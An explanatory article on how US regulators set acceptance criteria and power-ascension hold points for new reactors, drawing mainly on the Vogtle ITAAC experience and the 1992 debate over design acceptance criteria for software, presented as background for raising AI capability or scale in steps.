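# Nuclear plant acceptance criteria and power ascension hold points, and what they offer for raising AI autonomy or scale in steps

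## What has to happen before a new reactor may run at full power?

A new nuclear power plant in the United States goes through a long series of tests before it runs at full power. The licensee, the company that holds the license to build or run the plant, first shows that the plant matches its design and that its systems work without fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, must give permission before the licensee loads fuel. The licensee then starts the reactor at almost no power and raises the power in steps, usually over several months.

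An acceptance criterion is a result, written down before a test or inspection, that the licensee must obtain for the item to pass. A hold point is a stage in the climb to full power where the licensee must stop until named people have reviewed the results and approved continuing.

### Heat, power and the chain reaction

A reactor makes heat by fission. A neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus splits, and the fragments heat the fuel around them. Each split also frees two or three neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. When each fission leads on average to exactly one more, the chain reaction continues at a steady rate and the reactor is called critical. This is the normal condition of a running reactor at almost any power level, from a few watts to a few billion. To raise the power, operators let each fission cause slightly more than one further fission on average,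 then bring the average back to one when the reactor reaches the higher level.

Control rods, which absorb neutrons, are one of the main ways to adjust that balance. A reactor trip, also called a scram, inserts the rods quickly, and the chain reaction dies away within seconds. An operator can order a trip, and an automatic system starts one if it detects a condition outside set limits.

Engineers measure a reactor's output as thermal power, the heat it produces per second. Its rated power is the most thermal power its license allows, which may be around 3,400 megawatts (MW) for a large American reactor. The turbine and generator turn about a third of that heat into electricity. "Fifty percent power" means half the rated thermal power.

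All commercial power reactors running in the United States use ordinary water to cool the core, and they come in two types. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling in bulk. That water heats a separate body of water, which turns to steam and drives the turbine. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. Operators of a boiling-water reactor can also change its power by adjusting how fast water flows through the core, so they specify its test conditions by both power and flow.

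### Why the power goes up in steps

A reactor keeps producing heat after a trip stops fission, because the fragments of split atoms, called fission products, are mostly radioactive and give off heat as they decay. Just after a trip, this decay heat is about 6 to 7 percent of the reactor's power before the trip. The plant has to keep removing it for days and weeks. At Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima in 2011, the reactors had already tripped, and decay heat melted the fuel when cooling failed.

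If decay heat is 6.5 percent of the earlier power, a reactor rated at 3,400 MW that trips from full power still produces 0.065 × 3,400 = 221 MW. If it trips from 5 percent power, or 170 MW, it still produces 0.065 × 170 = 11 MW. If all of this heat went into water already at 100 °C, it would boil off about 100 kilograms every second in the first case and about 5 in the second. If a pump or valve turned out not to work, the operators would have a much smaller problem in the second case, and much more time to solve it.

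The difference grows with time, because a reactor in its first tests has not been running for long. A rough formula that the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner worked out in the 1940s gives decay heat as a share of the earlier power $P_0$:

$$\frac{P(t)}{P_0} \approx 0.066\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the time since the trip and $T$ is the time the reactor had been running at $P_0$, both in seconds. One day after the trip, a reactor that had run for a year at full power still produces about 16 MW of heat. One that had run for a week at 5 percent produces about 0.4 MW, which is a fortieth as much, even though it ran at a twentieth of the power.

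The same goes for the radioactive material that an accident could release. Iodine-131, with a half-life of eight days, levels off after several weeks at an amount proportional to the power. Cesium-137, with a half-life of 30 years, builds up roughly in proportion to the total energy the fuel has produced. The fuel therefore contains little of either early in the tests.

The NRC gives a more practical reason in its guidance on startup testing, Regulatory Guide 1.68, *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). Design or construction faults found as power is raised are easier to fix if the reactor has produced little power and so has accumulated few fission products. Radiation slows repairs, and some equipment is hard to reach once a plant has run at power for a long time.

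Both arguments are strongest at low power. At 50 percent power, a trip of the same reactor leaves about 110 MW of decay heat, which is still substantial. The case for stopping at the higher levels therefore depends more on what engineers learn there, because they can check their predictions at each level before relying on them at the next.

### The order of the tests

Construction tests come first. At the South Texas Project Electric Generating Station (STPEGS), these included calibrating instruments, flushing pipes, and checking electrical continuity and the direction in which pumps turned, according to the *Initial Test Program* in the plant's safety report. Preoperational tests of whole systems follow, still without fuel in the reactor. In a pressurized-water reactor, they include hot functional testing, in which the crew brings the cooling system up to operating temperature and pressure,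 largely with heat from the coolant pumps.

A combined license, described below, comes with a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC), and the licensee must meet all of them before loading fuel. Some things cannot go on the list because they can't be tested without fuel in the reactor, so they have to wait for the startup tests. The NRC's examples are the closing of the main steam valves at high flow and the turbine's sudden loss of its entire electrical load at 100 percent power.

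Startup testing begins when the crew loads the fuel. After some further checks, operators withdraw the control rods in a prescribed order, watching the neutron count, until the reactor goes critical for the first time. Low-power tests come next, at up to about 5 percent of rated power. They show, among other things, whether the core responds to its control rods as the designers calculated. In the last phase, power ascension, the operators raise the reactor to full power in steps, holding it steady for tests at each level, called a plateau.

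The NRC wants the tests arranged so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. This is hard because some tests require a running reactor, and some safety equipment has to be ready before the reactor runs. Past schedules have typically allowed at least nine months for preoperational testing and three for startup testing, and a company that wants to go significantly faster should justify it. But a prolonged power ascension may indicate weak operating and maintenance staff or a basic design problem.

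Besides finding broken equipment, the tests check the computer models and assumptions behind the accident analysis and familiarize the staff with the plant. They also try out the written operating and emergency procedures, which could fail when the crew uses them even if all the equipment passes its tests.

The table shows who decides at each stage, with the South Texas arrangements standing for the licensee's side. Other plants use other titles.

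| Stage | For the licensee (South Texas) | For the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Construction tests | The startup manager approves the test procedures | Inspects |
| Preoperational tests | A joint test group reviews the results; the startup manager approves them | Inspects |
| Fuel loading | The plant operations department directs it | Must first issue an operating license (Part 50) or find that the acceptance criteria are met (Part 52) |
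| First criticality and low-power tests | The plant manager has overall responsibility | Inspects; under Part 50 it may at first license low power only |
| Power ascension | The plant manager has overall responsibility; shift managers may stop a test | Inspects, and enforces any conditions in the license |

The joint test group at South Texas included the utility's operating and engineering staff, the construction manager Bechtel and the reactor supplier Westinghouse. These organizations carried out the licensee's review together, but the group's chairman gave final approval of the results. The chairman was the startup manager, whose job was to get the plant started. The operating staff took over responsibility when fuel loading began, so the people in charge of raising power would also have to run the plant afterwards.

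The NRC makes its largest decision before any fuel is loaded into the reactor. After that, its inspectors observe, but the licensee is primarily responsible for reviewing the results at each power level before moving to the next.

### Three routes to a license

The permission a plant needs before loading fuel depends on which part of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations the company applied under.

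Part 50 dates from 1956 and has two steps. The company first applies for a construction permit, which requires only a preliminary design, and then for an operating license when construction is well advanced. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, Unit 1 received its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating license in July 1976 (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, 2026). Unit 2 received its permit in May 1974 and its license in August 1987, after the accident at Three Mile Island had led the NRC to tighten its requirements. A company in this position has spent most of the money before it knows whether, and on what terms, it may run the plant. The NRC can also grant a low-power license, which allows fuel loading and tests at up to about 5 percent of full power while other questions remain open.

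Under Part 52, which the NRC created in 1989, a company can obtain a combined license for construction and operation before it builds the reactor. Most questions about the design are therefore settled before construction. The company must then show that the finished plant matches what the NRC approved, which it does through the inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria (ITAAC).

Part 53 is the newest route. An applicant can use it to license any type of reactor, and more of the case rests on risk analysis. When the NRC (2026) announced the final rule in March 2026, it explained that Part 50 was developed around reactors cooled with ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to request exemptions from requirements that did not fit them. According to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investors' newsletter (Gayed, 2026), the NRC said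 in November that it had not yet received any Part 53 applications.

### The rewrite of the rules

All of this is under revision. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives deadlines of nine months for proposed rules and eighteen months for final rules and guidance. Because the order covers guidance, it applies to Regulatory Guide 1.68 too.

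The NRC's 18-month deadline for overhauling its rules under Executive Order 14300 expired on November 23, 2026. In March, NRC officials had told a public meeting that they were on target to meet it (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By September, NRC chairman Ho Nieh was telling Reuters that the work would go on "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). The dates in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), taken from the NRC's website on September 1, are consistent with Nieh's statement. The final rule on microreactors is expected in January 2027 and the main rule on reactor licensing, oversight and siting on February 26, with several others to follow by the end of March.

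In early December 2026 the rewrite is partly done, and the largest piece for power reactors is still a proposal. One finished rule lets applicants use test data from reactors the Departments of Energy and War have demonstrated. The NRC calls it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). Applicants still have to identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Another final rule sets schedules for contested hearings, in which members of the public or other parties challenge an application. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the NRC now aims to finish most of these hearings in about a year, partly by starting them before its staff have completed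 their technical review.

In a third change, the NRC is narrowing the reviews done by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress wrote into the Atomic Energy Act. The committee will focus on safety-significant matters, especially "truly novel or noteworthy" ones, according to the agency's announcement, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). Gayed writes that the rule came out on November 17 and takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless significant adverse comments force the NRC to withdraw it.

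People disagree about whether the order has weakened the NRC's independence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argues that it has, partly because the NRC must now submit changes in its regulations to the White House for approval. Nieh told Murphy that the agency still makes and owns its decisions and will not approve an unsafe plant, whatever the timetable. He did not deny the White House review, but he denied that it makes the agency less independent. Longstreth and colleagues, who favor faster licensing, worry that sweeping change could slow the agency down while it learns its own new rules, and could reduce public confidence in it.

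People who think about AI rollout look to reactor startup because AI developers also expand what a system may do, and how many people use it, in stages. They have to judge each stage on evidence from earlier, smaller ones. Nuclear engineers and regulators have decades of records of doing this with written pass criteria and named people who can refuse to proceed.

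## How are pass criteria fixed before construction and checked before fuel is loaded?

For a reactor with a combined license, the NRC fixes the pass criteria before construction by writing them into the license as inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Only two reactors have gone through the whole process: Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, run by Southern Nuclear Operating Company. Both are Westinghouse AP1000s, and the NRC licensed them in February 2012. A month later it licensed two more AP1000s at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, but their owner stopped building them in 2017, so almost all experience with ITAAC comes from Vogtle.

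### Why the NRC moved the decision forward

Under the two-step procedure of Part 50, a company could finish a plant and then wait years for permission to run it. Construction of Seabrook Unit 1 in New Hampshire ended in 1986, but a dispute over emergency planning delayed its full-power license until 1990. NRC officials Nist and Lopez-Santiago explain in the *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024) that one aim of Part 52 was to end unnecessary delays to finished plants.

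The NRC's solution was to hear objections to the design before construction and limit any later hearing to whether the finished plant met the criteria. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an antinuclear group, and others challenged this rule in court. In 1990 a three-judge federal appeals panel partly agreed with them, holding that the NRC could not exclude significant new information that emerged during construction. The full court overruled the panel in 1992 and upheld the rule. Later that year, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which wrote ITAAC and the limited hearing into the Atomic Energy Act.

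The Atomic Energy Act now requires criteria that are "necessary and sufficient" to provide reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, in line with its license and the law. Because the criteria are meant to be sufficient, if the NRC leaves something important off the list, it would have to change the license or issue a separate order to stop a licensee that meets every criterion from starting up. The word "necessary" gives companies grounds to argue that an entry doesn't belong on the list.

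### One entry and its three parts

Each entry has three parts. The first is a design commitment, which is something the finished plant must have or do. The second is the inspection, test or analysis the licensee will use to check it, and the third is the acceptance criterion.

Entry 819 on Unit 3's list concerns the gap between the auxiliary building, which houses safety equipment, and the annex building next to it. The design commitment is that the buildings stand far enough apart not to collide in an earthquake, and Southern had to check this by inspecting the gap after construction. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2020), a ruling by a panel of NRC judges, gives the acceptance criterion as a "3-inch minimum gap" above ground level.

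### From the first notice to the finding

If the licensee has not completed an entry 225 days before it plans to load fuel, it must send the NRC an uncompleted-item notice. For entry 819, the notice would explain how Southern planned to inspect the gap. These notices are mainly for members of the public who might want a hearing, and they have no formal role in the NRC's final decision. Southern sent many of them early and asked the staff to review them anyway, which revealed some disagreements about wording early enough to resolve them.

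After doing the inspection, the licensee sends a closure notice. The NRC staff reviewed every notice, according to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*. They checked that the notice reproduced the entry in the license word for word, that the licensee had done everything the entry called for, and that the reported result met the criterion. They rejected a notice that reported only an inspection if the entry also required an analysis. This review could establish only that the licensee's account, if true, satisfied the entry, because it did not include measuring the gap.

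The NRC checked such accounts through inspections. Its staff scored each entry by how much assurance they could gain from inspecting it, and targeted those with high scores. At first they also targeted every entry on security and emergency planning, and every entry with design acceptance criteria, which let the NRC approve a method for finishing part of the design instead of the finished design. After several adjustments, they targeted about 37 percent of the entries on Unit 3's list. The inspectors also compared a sample of closure notices with the records behind them. For entries they did not target, the NRC had to rely more on its inspections of Southern's general programs, such as quality assurance.

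Later work, such as rebuilding part of one of the walls, can reopen a closed entry. Ordinary maintenance doesn't require a new notice. But if an engineering change undermines the reason for closing the entry, or if the original notice contained a serious error, the licensee must send a post-closure notice showing that the plant still meets the criterion. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* (2024), a set of slides, lists 824 closure notices and nine post-closure notices for the two units.

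When the licensee has closed every entry, it sends the NRC an "All ITAAC Complete" letter. The NRC must then decide under 10 CFR 52.103(g) whether the plant meets all the acceptance criteria. The commissioners have delegated this decision to the staff. If the staff find that the plant meets the criteria, the licensee may load fuel and run the plant under the terms of its license. The finding also ends the legal force of the ITAAC, and other rules govern any later changes to the plant.

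At Vogtle, the NRC made the finding five days after the letter for Unit 3 and eight days after the letter for Unit 4. Its procedure allowed up to 17 days. By then the staff had been reviewing notices for years and had already drafted and reviewed the supporting documents. No new problem came up in either period, so Vogtle doesn't show how well the NRC would handle one with a finished plant waiting to start.

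### What a challenger has to show

The NRC must give the public a chance to request a hearing before the licensee loads fuel. The NRC (2020) published its notice of that opportunity for Unit 3 in February 2020, when Southern still planned to load fuel that November. At the time, 280 of the entries remained open.

A challenger has to make a prima facie showing, which means offering evidence that would prove the case if nobody rebutted it. The evidence must show that the plant does not or will not meet at least one criterion, and that this would have specific consequences in operation, serious enough to undermine reasonable assurance that the public is safe. The challenger has to identify the part of the licensee's notice that is wrong or incomplete, and must first ask the licensee for any missing information. Challengers cannot argue that the criteria themselves are too weak, because the NRC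 approved them with the license. They have to raise that objection another way, such as by petitioning the NRC to change its rules or take enforcement action.

On April 20, 2020, Nuclear Watch South, an environmental group in Atlanta, requested a hearing. It called the notices for entries 760 and 761, which cover concrete walls around the reactor and the building that shields it, "grossly incomplete". A civil engineer who had worked on the ITAAC team at Vogtle supported the petition, according to the group's *Environmentalists Petition to Block Vogtle 3 Nuclear Fuel Load* (2020).

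The NRC's record of the vote shows that all five commissioners voted to deny the request. They gave their reasons in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2020). The group had neither asked Southern for the missing information nor explained its standing, its legal right to take part. It had not identified a specific way the alleged defects would make the plant unsafe to run. The engineer had endorsed the petition's claims without giving reasons for them.

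The petition had such basic gaps that its failure is weak evidence of how a well-prepared one would do, but a well-prepared challenger would also have had a hard time. Much of the work was unfinished, so the challenger would have had to predict that it would fail the checks, using only Southern's summaries of how they would be done. The final test reports did not exist yet, and a licensee can keep them at the site for NRC inspectors instead of filing them. Southern's notices also followed a template that the industry had written and the NRC staff had endorsed, which the commissioners counted in the notices' favor.

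Even a successful hearing request need not delay startup, because the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC allow interim operation during the hearing if it finds reasonable assurance of adequate protection.

### Why 875 entries became 398

The figures for Unit 4 come from the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 4*, and the hours for both units come from the NRC's slides.

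| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries at licensing | 875 | 869 |
| Entries at the end | 398 | 364 |
| Direct inspection hours, approximately | 34,400 | 19,100 |
| "All ITAAC Complete" letter | July 29, 2022 | July 20, 2023 |
| Finding | August 3, 2022 | July 28, 2023 |

Inspectors spent far less time on Unit 4, mostly because they had learned from Unit 3 and because Unit 4 needed less rework. Direct hours include only inspections, watching tests and reviewing completion records. *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, by Southern's ITAAC manager, Roberts, gives a total of 143,000 inspection hours for both units up to mid-2022, which also includes indirect work such as travel, preparation and writing reports. Roberts also counts 215 licensing actions from 2012 to 2022, in which the NRC approved license changes, exemptions from its rules or alternatives to technical codes. Some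 of these actions changed the list itself.

Southern wanted a shorter list because each entry needed its own closure notice, which had to pass several internal reviews. The company asked the NRC to merge similar entries and delete some whose purpose another entry already served. It could have saved some of this work without changing the list, because the NRC's rules don't prohibit a licensee from submitting closure notices for several entries together.

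If this were the whole explanation, the fall from 875 to 398 would not have weakened the checks. The evidence mostly supports that explanation. The NRC's *Key for Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC) Status Report*, the final list for Unit 3, marks 21 of the first 45 entries as deleted, and two license amendments account for 20 of those. That looks more like bulk reorganization than a company removing the particular criteria it couldn't meet. However, the list does not distinguish between entries that Southern merged and entries that it dropped.

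Merging delayed some closures, because the licensee couldn't close a merged entry until it had finished every part. Some work from early in construction therefore stayed officially open until near the end. The NRC had expected the review of a merged notice to take as long as reviewing its parts separately, but reviewers spent about as long on the large merged notices as on small ones. Nist and Lopez-Santiago attribute this mainly to the early reviews of uncompleted-item notices. Reviewers may also have looked at each part less closely, which the review times alone can't rule out.

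Counting the entries would not show whether criteria had been loosened, because the NRC can relax a criterion while its entry stays on the list. For example, entry 819 originally required a gap of at least 4 inches, and the NRC approved a reduction to 3 inches in February 2018. Southern then found that part of the auxiliary building's wall bulged outward, leaving a gap of 2 3/16 inches. In February 2020 it asked the NRC to lower the minimum to 2 1/16 inches for that area.

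Southern supported the request with computer models of how far the buildings would move in an earthquake. It concluded that the gap between them would stay above 1 inch, which was the requirement behind the original criterion. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League's *Petition for Leave to Intervene and Request for Hearing* (2020) opposed the change, arguing that the reactor's foundation was sinking and that Southern was misdescribing the problem as a local defect in a wall. The NRC staff approved the change on August 4, 2020. Six days later the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board ruled that the group had standing but had not raised an admissible issue.

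Southern missed a criterion, and the NRC changed the criterion to fit the wall as built. Writing criteria down in advance should make such changes difficult, and this one was fairly difficult. Southern had to admit the defect publicly, explain why the smaller gap was safe and get the NRC's approval. The NRC staff could also judge the new number against the 1-inch requirement. Without that requirement, they would have had only Southern's word that 3 inches had been more than necessary.

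### The cable-separation findings

The most serious construction problem at Unit 3 involved its safety-related electrical cables. Engineers run these cables in separate groups so that a fire or electrical fault in one group leaves another working. They also keep the safety-related cables away from those that serve ordinary equipment.

In November and December 2020, Southern's staff wrote 57 reports of cables that were too close together. Further inspections found more, and in March 2021 the company stopped the affected work. Its investigation found that quality-control inspectors had missed some of the defects in installations they checked. Southern blamed a culture across the construction organization in which people did not follow or enforce standards. The company's quality assurance group had listed related problems as its top concern in December, but did not issue a formal finding until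 March 12.

The NRC sent a special inspection team in June. According to the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021), the inspectors found that cables inside switchgear cabinets did not have the required 1-inch separation. On July 6, four days after the on-site inspection ended, Southern recorded that it needed to extend its own search to wiring inside cabinets and panels.

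The NRC grades construction findings by color, from Green (very low significance) through White and Yellow to Red. In November 2021 it issued two White findings, one for the cabinets and one for Southern's failure to identify and correct the wider problems promptly. The inspectors closed both in March 2022, after reviewing Southern's explanation of the causes and its corrective actions.

Cable separation was on the ITAAC list, so Southern had to correct the defects before loading fuel, but the people who found them were not working through the list. Southern found most of them through its own reports and walkdowns, and the special inspection excluded ITAAC from its scope. The NRC recorded 121 findings at Unit 3 in all. It classed 64 as ITAAC findings, meaning that they concerned whether the plant met a particular criterion, and rated all of these Green. It classed the two White findings as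 construction findings.

The list did give the problem a deadline. To satisfy the relevant entry, Southern planned to check cable separation in every room of the buildings around the reactor, and it could not load fuel until it had done so. Those final checks might have found the defects even if nobody had noticed them earlier. But quality-control inspectors had already missed some of them once, and a closure notice based on another poor inspection could have looked fine to an NRC reviewer.

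The deadline for requesting a hearing had passed in April 2020, months before the cable problem emerged. Any outside challenger who wanted to use the new evidence would also have had to ask permission to file late.

### Complaints about the list

Nist and Lopez-Santiago found two kinds of problems with the wording of ITAAC. First, some entries were vague. Several required tests under "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow, but neither the license nor the safety report defined those conditions. Second, Southern and the NRC read one requirement differently. Southern thought it only had to inspect the arrangement of the barriers that keep intruders out, while the NRC also wanted proof that the barriers worked.

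Other entries were too specific. One required nitrogen for a test of a tank in the emergency cooling system. Compressed air would have worked just as well, but Southern needed a license amendment and an exemption to use it. Another required a coating to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot, and when one batch came in at 99.88, the company had to justify using it with an analysis. A third required an inspection of certain cable sheaths as installed in the plant, but workers could install them only after fuel loading, which could not begin until the plant had met the criteria. The NRC removed the words "as-built" from that entry.

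These misses were trivial, but the NRC could not legally ignore them, because it must find that the plant meets all the acceptance criteria. At operating reactors, its staff can drop a compliance question that would take a lot of work to resolve and has very little bearing on safety. They cannot simply do the same for ITAAC, but they did create a category of minor findings, which reduced the effort somewhat.

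The NRC had chosen many of its inspections years in advance, but Southern's construction schedule kept changing. Inspectors were left "chasing" particular entries and sometimes arrived before the work was ready. Nist and Lopez-Santiago recommend inspecting a representative sample of each area of construction instead. That would waste less time, though a fixed list prevents anyone from quietly leaving out an inspection because it is inconvenient.

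The industry wants fewer ITAAC. *Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned* (Nichol, 2022), a presentation for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, argues that ITAAC should not check detailed design features one for one. It proposes leaving out equipment that doesn't matter much to safety and giving credit for the licensee's existing quality programs. The cable findings are a reason for caution about giving that credit, because those programs had failed. Roberts wanted to drop ITAAC that only repeat a regulation. The NRC's reviewers accepted much of the industry's advice but rejected this proposal, since one purpose of ITAAC is to verify that the plant complies with regulations.

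It is harder to establish how much time ITAAC added. Nichol attributes 11 months of delay to approval of the design and 8 months to the construction license, but both came before the ITAAC work at the site. He gives no figure for ITAAC. Unit 3 entered commercial operation in July 2023, about seven years later than first planned. Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC caused no unnecessary delay during construction. They were assessing their own agency, but the short wait between the letter and the finding supports their conclusion, at least for the final stage.

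The two environmental groups' complaints were the opposite of the industry's. Nuclear Watch South thought the notices contained too little detail to verify, and the Blue Ridge group objected to relaxing a criterion after the builder had missed it. A shorter list with broader entries would save the licensee work but would probably make both problems worse for outsiders trying to check the plant.

In 2016, NRC staff issued standardized ITAAC for future reactors cooled with ordinary water, too late for Vogtle's license. In 2022, they proposed revising the requirement that licensees submit schedules for completing ITAAC. The rewrite of the NRC's rules under Executive Order 14300 could go further by changing what the notices must contain or how the NRC inspects the work. But only Congress can abolish ITAAC for combined licenses, because the Atomic Energy Act requires both the criteria and the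 finding.

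## What if the criteria cannot be written when approval is given?

The NRC could require a 3-inch gap at Vogtle because Westinghouse had already decided where the buildings would stand. But in the early 1990s, the agency was reviewing two reactor designs that were still partly unfinished, General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR) and Combustion Engineering's System 80+. Both companies wanted design certification, a Part 52 approval that lets later applicants use a standard design without defending its safety again.

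In February 1992 the head of the NRC's staff suggested a way to certify unfinished designs. *Use of Design Acceptance Criteria During 10 CFR Part 52 Design* (Taylor 1992), better known as SECY-92-053, proposed approving design acceptance criteria for the unfinished parts. These criteria are limits, procedures and methods that the eventual licensee must follow in completing the design, and they would go on the ITAAC list.

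### What the designers had left open

Taylor expected to need the criteria in four areas of the ABWR. One was instrumentation and control, the sensors and computers that monitor the reactor and start its safety systems.

| Part of the design | Why it was unfinished | What the NRC would approve instead |
|---|---|---|
| Piping | Final stress calculations needed data on valves and other equipment that nobody had bought yet | A method of calculation, which the staff would check on sample analyses |
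| Radiation shielding and ventilation | Sources of radiation and leaks also depended on equipment nobody had bought | Calculations to do after purchase, and limits for the results |
| Control room | Technology was changing quickly | A minimum set of alarms, displays and controls, plus a process for designing the rest |
| Digital instrumentation and control | Technology was changing quickly | The functions the system must perform, plus a process for developing the software |

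It was unclear whether Part 52 allowed this. An application had to contain enough information for the NRC to reach a final conclusion on every safety question about the design before certifying it. NRC guidance also ruled out using ITAAC to settle such questions. Taylor answered that the staff could reach a final conclusion from the criteria themselves, if the criteria were tight enough that no detail a licensee added later could meet them and still change that conclusion.

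Piping comes closest to meeting that condition. Engineers have an established method for calculating the stress in a pipe, and an engineering code limits that stress, so the NRC can approve the method and the limit before anyone knows the inputs. The software criteria mostly described how people should work, but a team can follow a good process and still write a program with a dangerous error.

### A software process for the ABWR

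In March 1993, GE sent the NRC a preliminary version of its criteria for the computers that would trip the reactor. *Submittal Supporting Accelerated ABWR Review Schedule* (Fox, 1993) describes the system as having four divisions, each with its own sensors and processors. One processor in each division compares the readings with set limits, and another compares the result with those of the other three divisions. The reactor trips if at least two of the four divisions signal a trip. A loss of power to the first processor counts as a trip signal.

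GE could therefore specify quite precisely what the system had to do, but it had not written the software. So it committed the licensee to a development process with seven phases: planning, design definition, software design, coding, integration, validation and change control. Each phase had to produce documents that recorded the state of the design and gave the next phase its starting point. At each phase, the developers had to address the safety-critical parts of the program, where an error could stop a safety function from working or make it act in an unsafe direction.

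The licensee needed separate plans for managing the work, controlling changes to the software, and verification and validation. The verification and validation plan called for independent checks of the design, reviews of the software at set stages, and testing. For example, if the reactor must trip above a certain pressure, the design documents would state this requirement, reviewers would check that the code carried it out, and testers would feed high pressure readings to the finished system to see whether it tripped.

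The licensee would produce this evidence, and NRC inspectors would judge it at review points agreed in advance. Under Taylor's scheme, an early ITAAC entry would cover the licensee's procedures for developing software, and later entries would cover key steps in following them. Taylor acknowledged that the criteria would be "general in nature", because the staff would accept several ways of building the system. In Fox's draft, other entries covered tests of each finished system's performance.

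One criterion for the AP1000's safety computers, quoted by Jackson (2008) in *Design Acceptance Criteria for Digital Instrumentations & Controls*, shows how general the wording could be. It covers hardware and software development, system integration and testing, and installation. To pass, the licensee needs a report concluding that its process defines responsibilities, activities and change controls for the documentation, reviews and tests at those stages. Inspectors can verify this objectively, as Taylor had wanted, by reading the report and checking the process against it. They would learn whether the licensee had organized the work properly, but not whether the reactor would trip.

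### Why software is the hard case

An engineer can test a pump at several flow rates and reasonably assume it will behave similarly at the rates in between. This assumption is much riskier for software, which can work correctly on one input and fail on a slightly different one. Engineers also cannot try every input. Ten sensors that each report one of 4,096 values have about $10^{36}$ possible combinations of readings. At a million tests per second, testing them all would take about $4 \times 10^{22}$ years, and the program's response may also depend on earlier readings.

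Redundancy helps less than it does with hardware. Suppose each of the four ABWR divisions fails to respond once in 1,000 demands, independently of the others. The reactor then fails to trip only if at least three divisions fail together. With $p = 10^{-3}$, the probability is

$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4 \approx 4 \times 10^{-9}.$$

But if all four divisions run the same program, one fault in it can disable them all at once. Engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure. If 1 percent of each division's failures came from a shared fault, the whole system would fail about once in 100,000 demands, which is 2,500 times the rate the formula gives. Adding a fifth division with the same program would not prevent these failures.

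Ivan Selin, the NRC's chairman, thought this was the main difficulty with software. In March 1992 he told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that checking individual modules was fairly easy compared with finding common-mode failures (NRC, *Periodic Meeting with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*, 1992). Harold Lewis, a committee member, added that software errors, unlike valve failures, can cause strange actions in another part of the plant at another time.

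### The argument over accepting a promise

The committee supported limited use of design acceptance criteria. It wanted a good reason for each use, such as changing technology, and criteria that were practical and technically unambiguous. Selin described the choice as between requiring more design now and accepting a promise about the design, and much of the meeting was about which promises to accept.

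Selin's case for the criteria was strongest for software. He argued that even a complete design on paper would add little, because testing requires the actual program. He also saw a risk in waiting, because he believed badly designed control rooms were already making operator error much more likely. He asked the committee to weigh the danger of settling on obsolete technology as well as the danger of approving an incomplete design.

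Lewis wanted to go further and license plants mainly by function, much as a building code regulates houses. The code sets out what a house must achieve without requiring anyone to review the whole house first, and builders who break it may have to tear out the work. He also thought the NRC's existing reviews were less thorough than they appeared, since the staff examined only a small fraction of any design.

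Two other members, Charles Wylie and Carlyle Michelson, thought GE was leaving out work it could already do. Wylie, who had spent 35 years designing power plants, could not see how to judge the effects of fires, floods and broken pipes without drawings showing where the major equipment, cables and ducts would go. Michelson estimated that designers could do perhaps 95 percent of the work before they needed data on purchased equipment. He said that much the same written requirements had existed for 20 years and had not prevented some "lousy jobs".

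James Carroll, also on the committee, was less worried about pipes and fires, because reactor vendors had dealt with them many times. He doubted that anyone knew enough to write meaningful criteria for control rooms or digital systems. His doubt is the more serious objection to the approach. The NRC could demand any drawings that GE was able to make but had left out. But if nobody knew how to write a good criterion for software, the NRC would write a poor one into the certification and hold the licensee to it years later.

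The committee also worried about standardization, one of the main purposes of Part 52. Different owners could hire different engineering firms, which might complete the same certified design in different ways. Selin expected most owners to copy the first plant, because proving that a new solution met the criteria would be expensive. Chester Siess, another member, agreed that they might, but pointed out that the plants could then all have the same weakness. He also saw an advantage in that the NRC could require a better way of meeting the criteria without recertifying the design.

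Taylor had already conceded that even if the staff and the licensee agreed early in construction that the licensee had met a criterion, an opponent could still challenge this in a hearing just before the plant started. A dispute over whether a software process was good enough would also be harder to settle than one over the width of a gap.

The commissioners did not decide at the meeting. James Curtiss was generally comfortable with the staff's rules for when to use the criteria. Kenneth Rogers wanted to restrict the criteria to a bare minimum of systems and thought nobody yet really knew what acceptable criteria would contain. On April 1, the Commission asked the committee to keep reviewing the approach as GE and the staff worked out the details.

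### From certification to a finished plant

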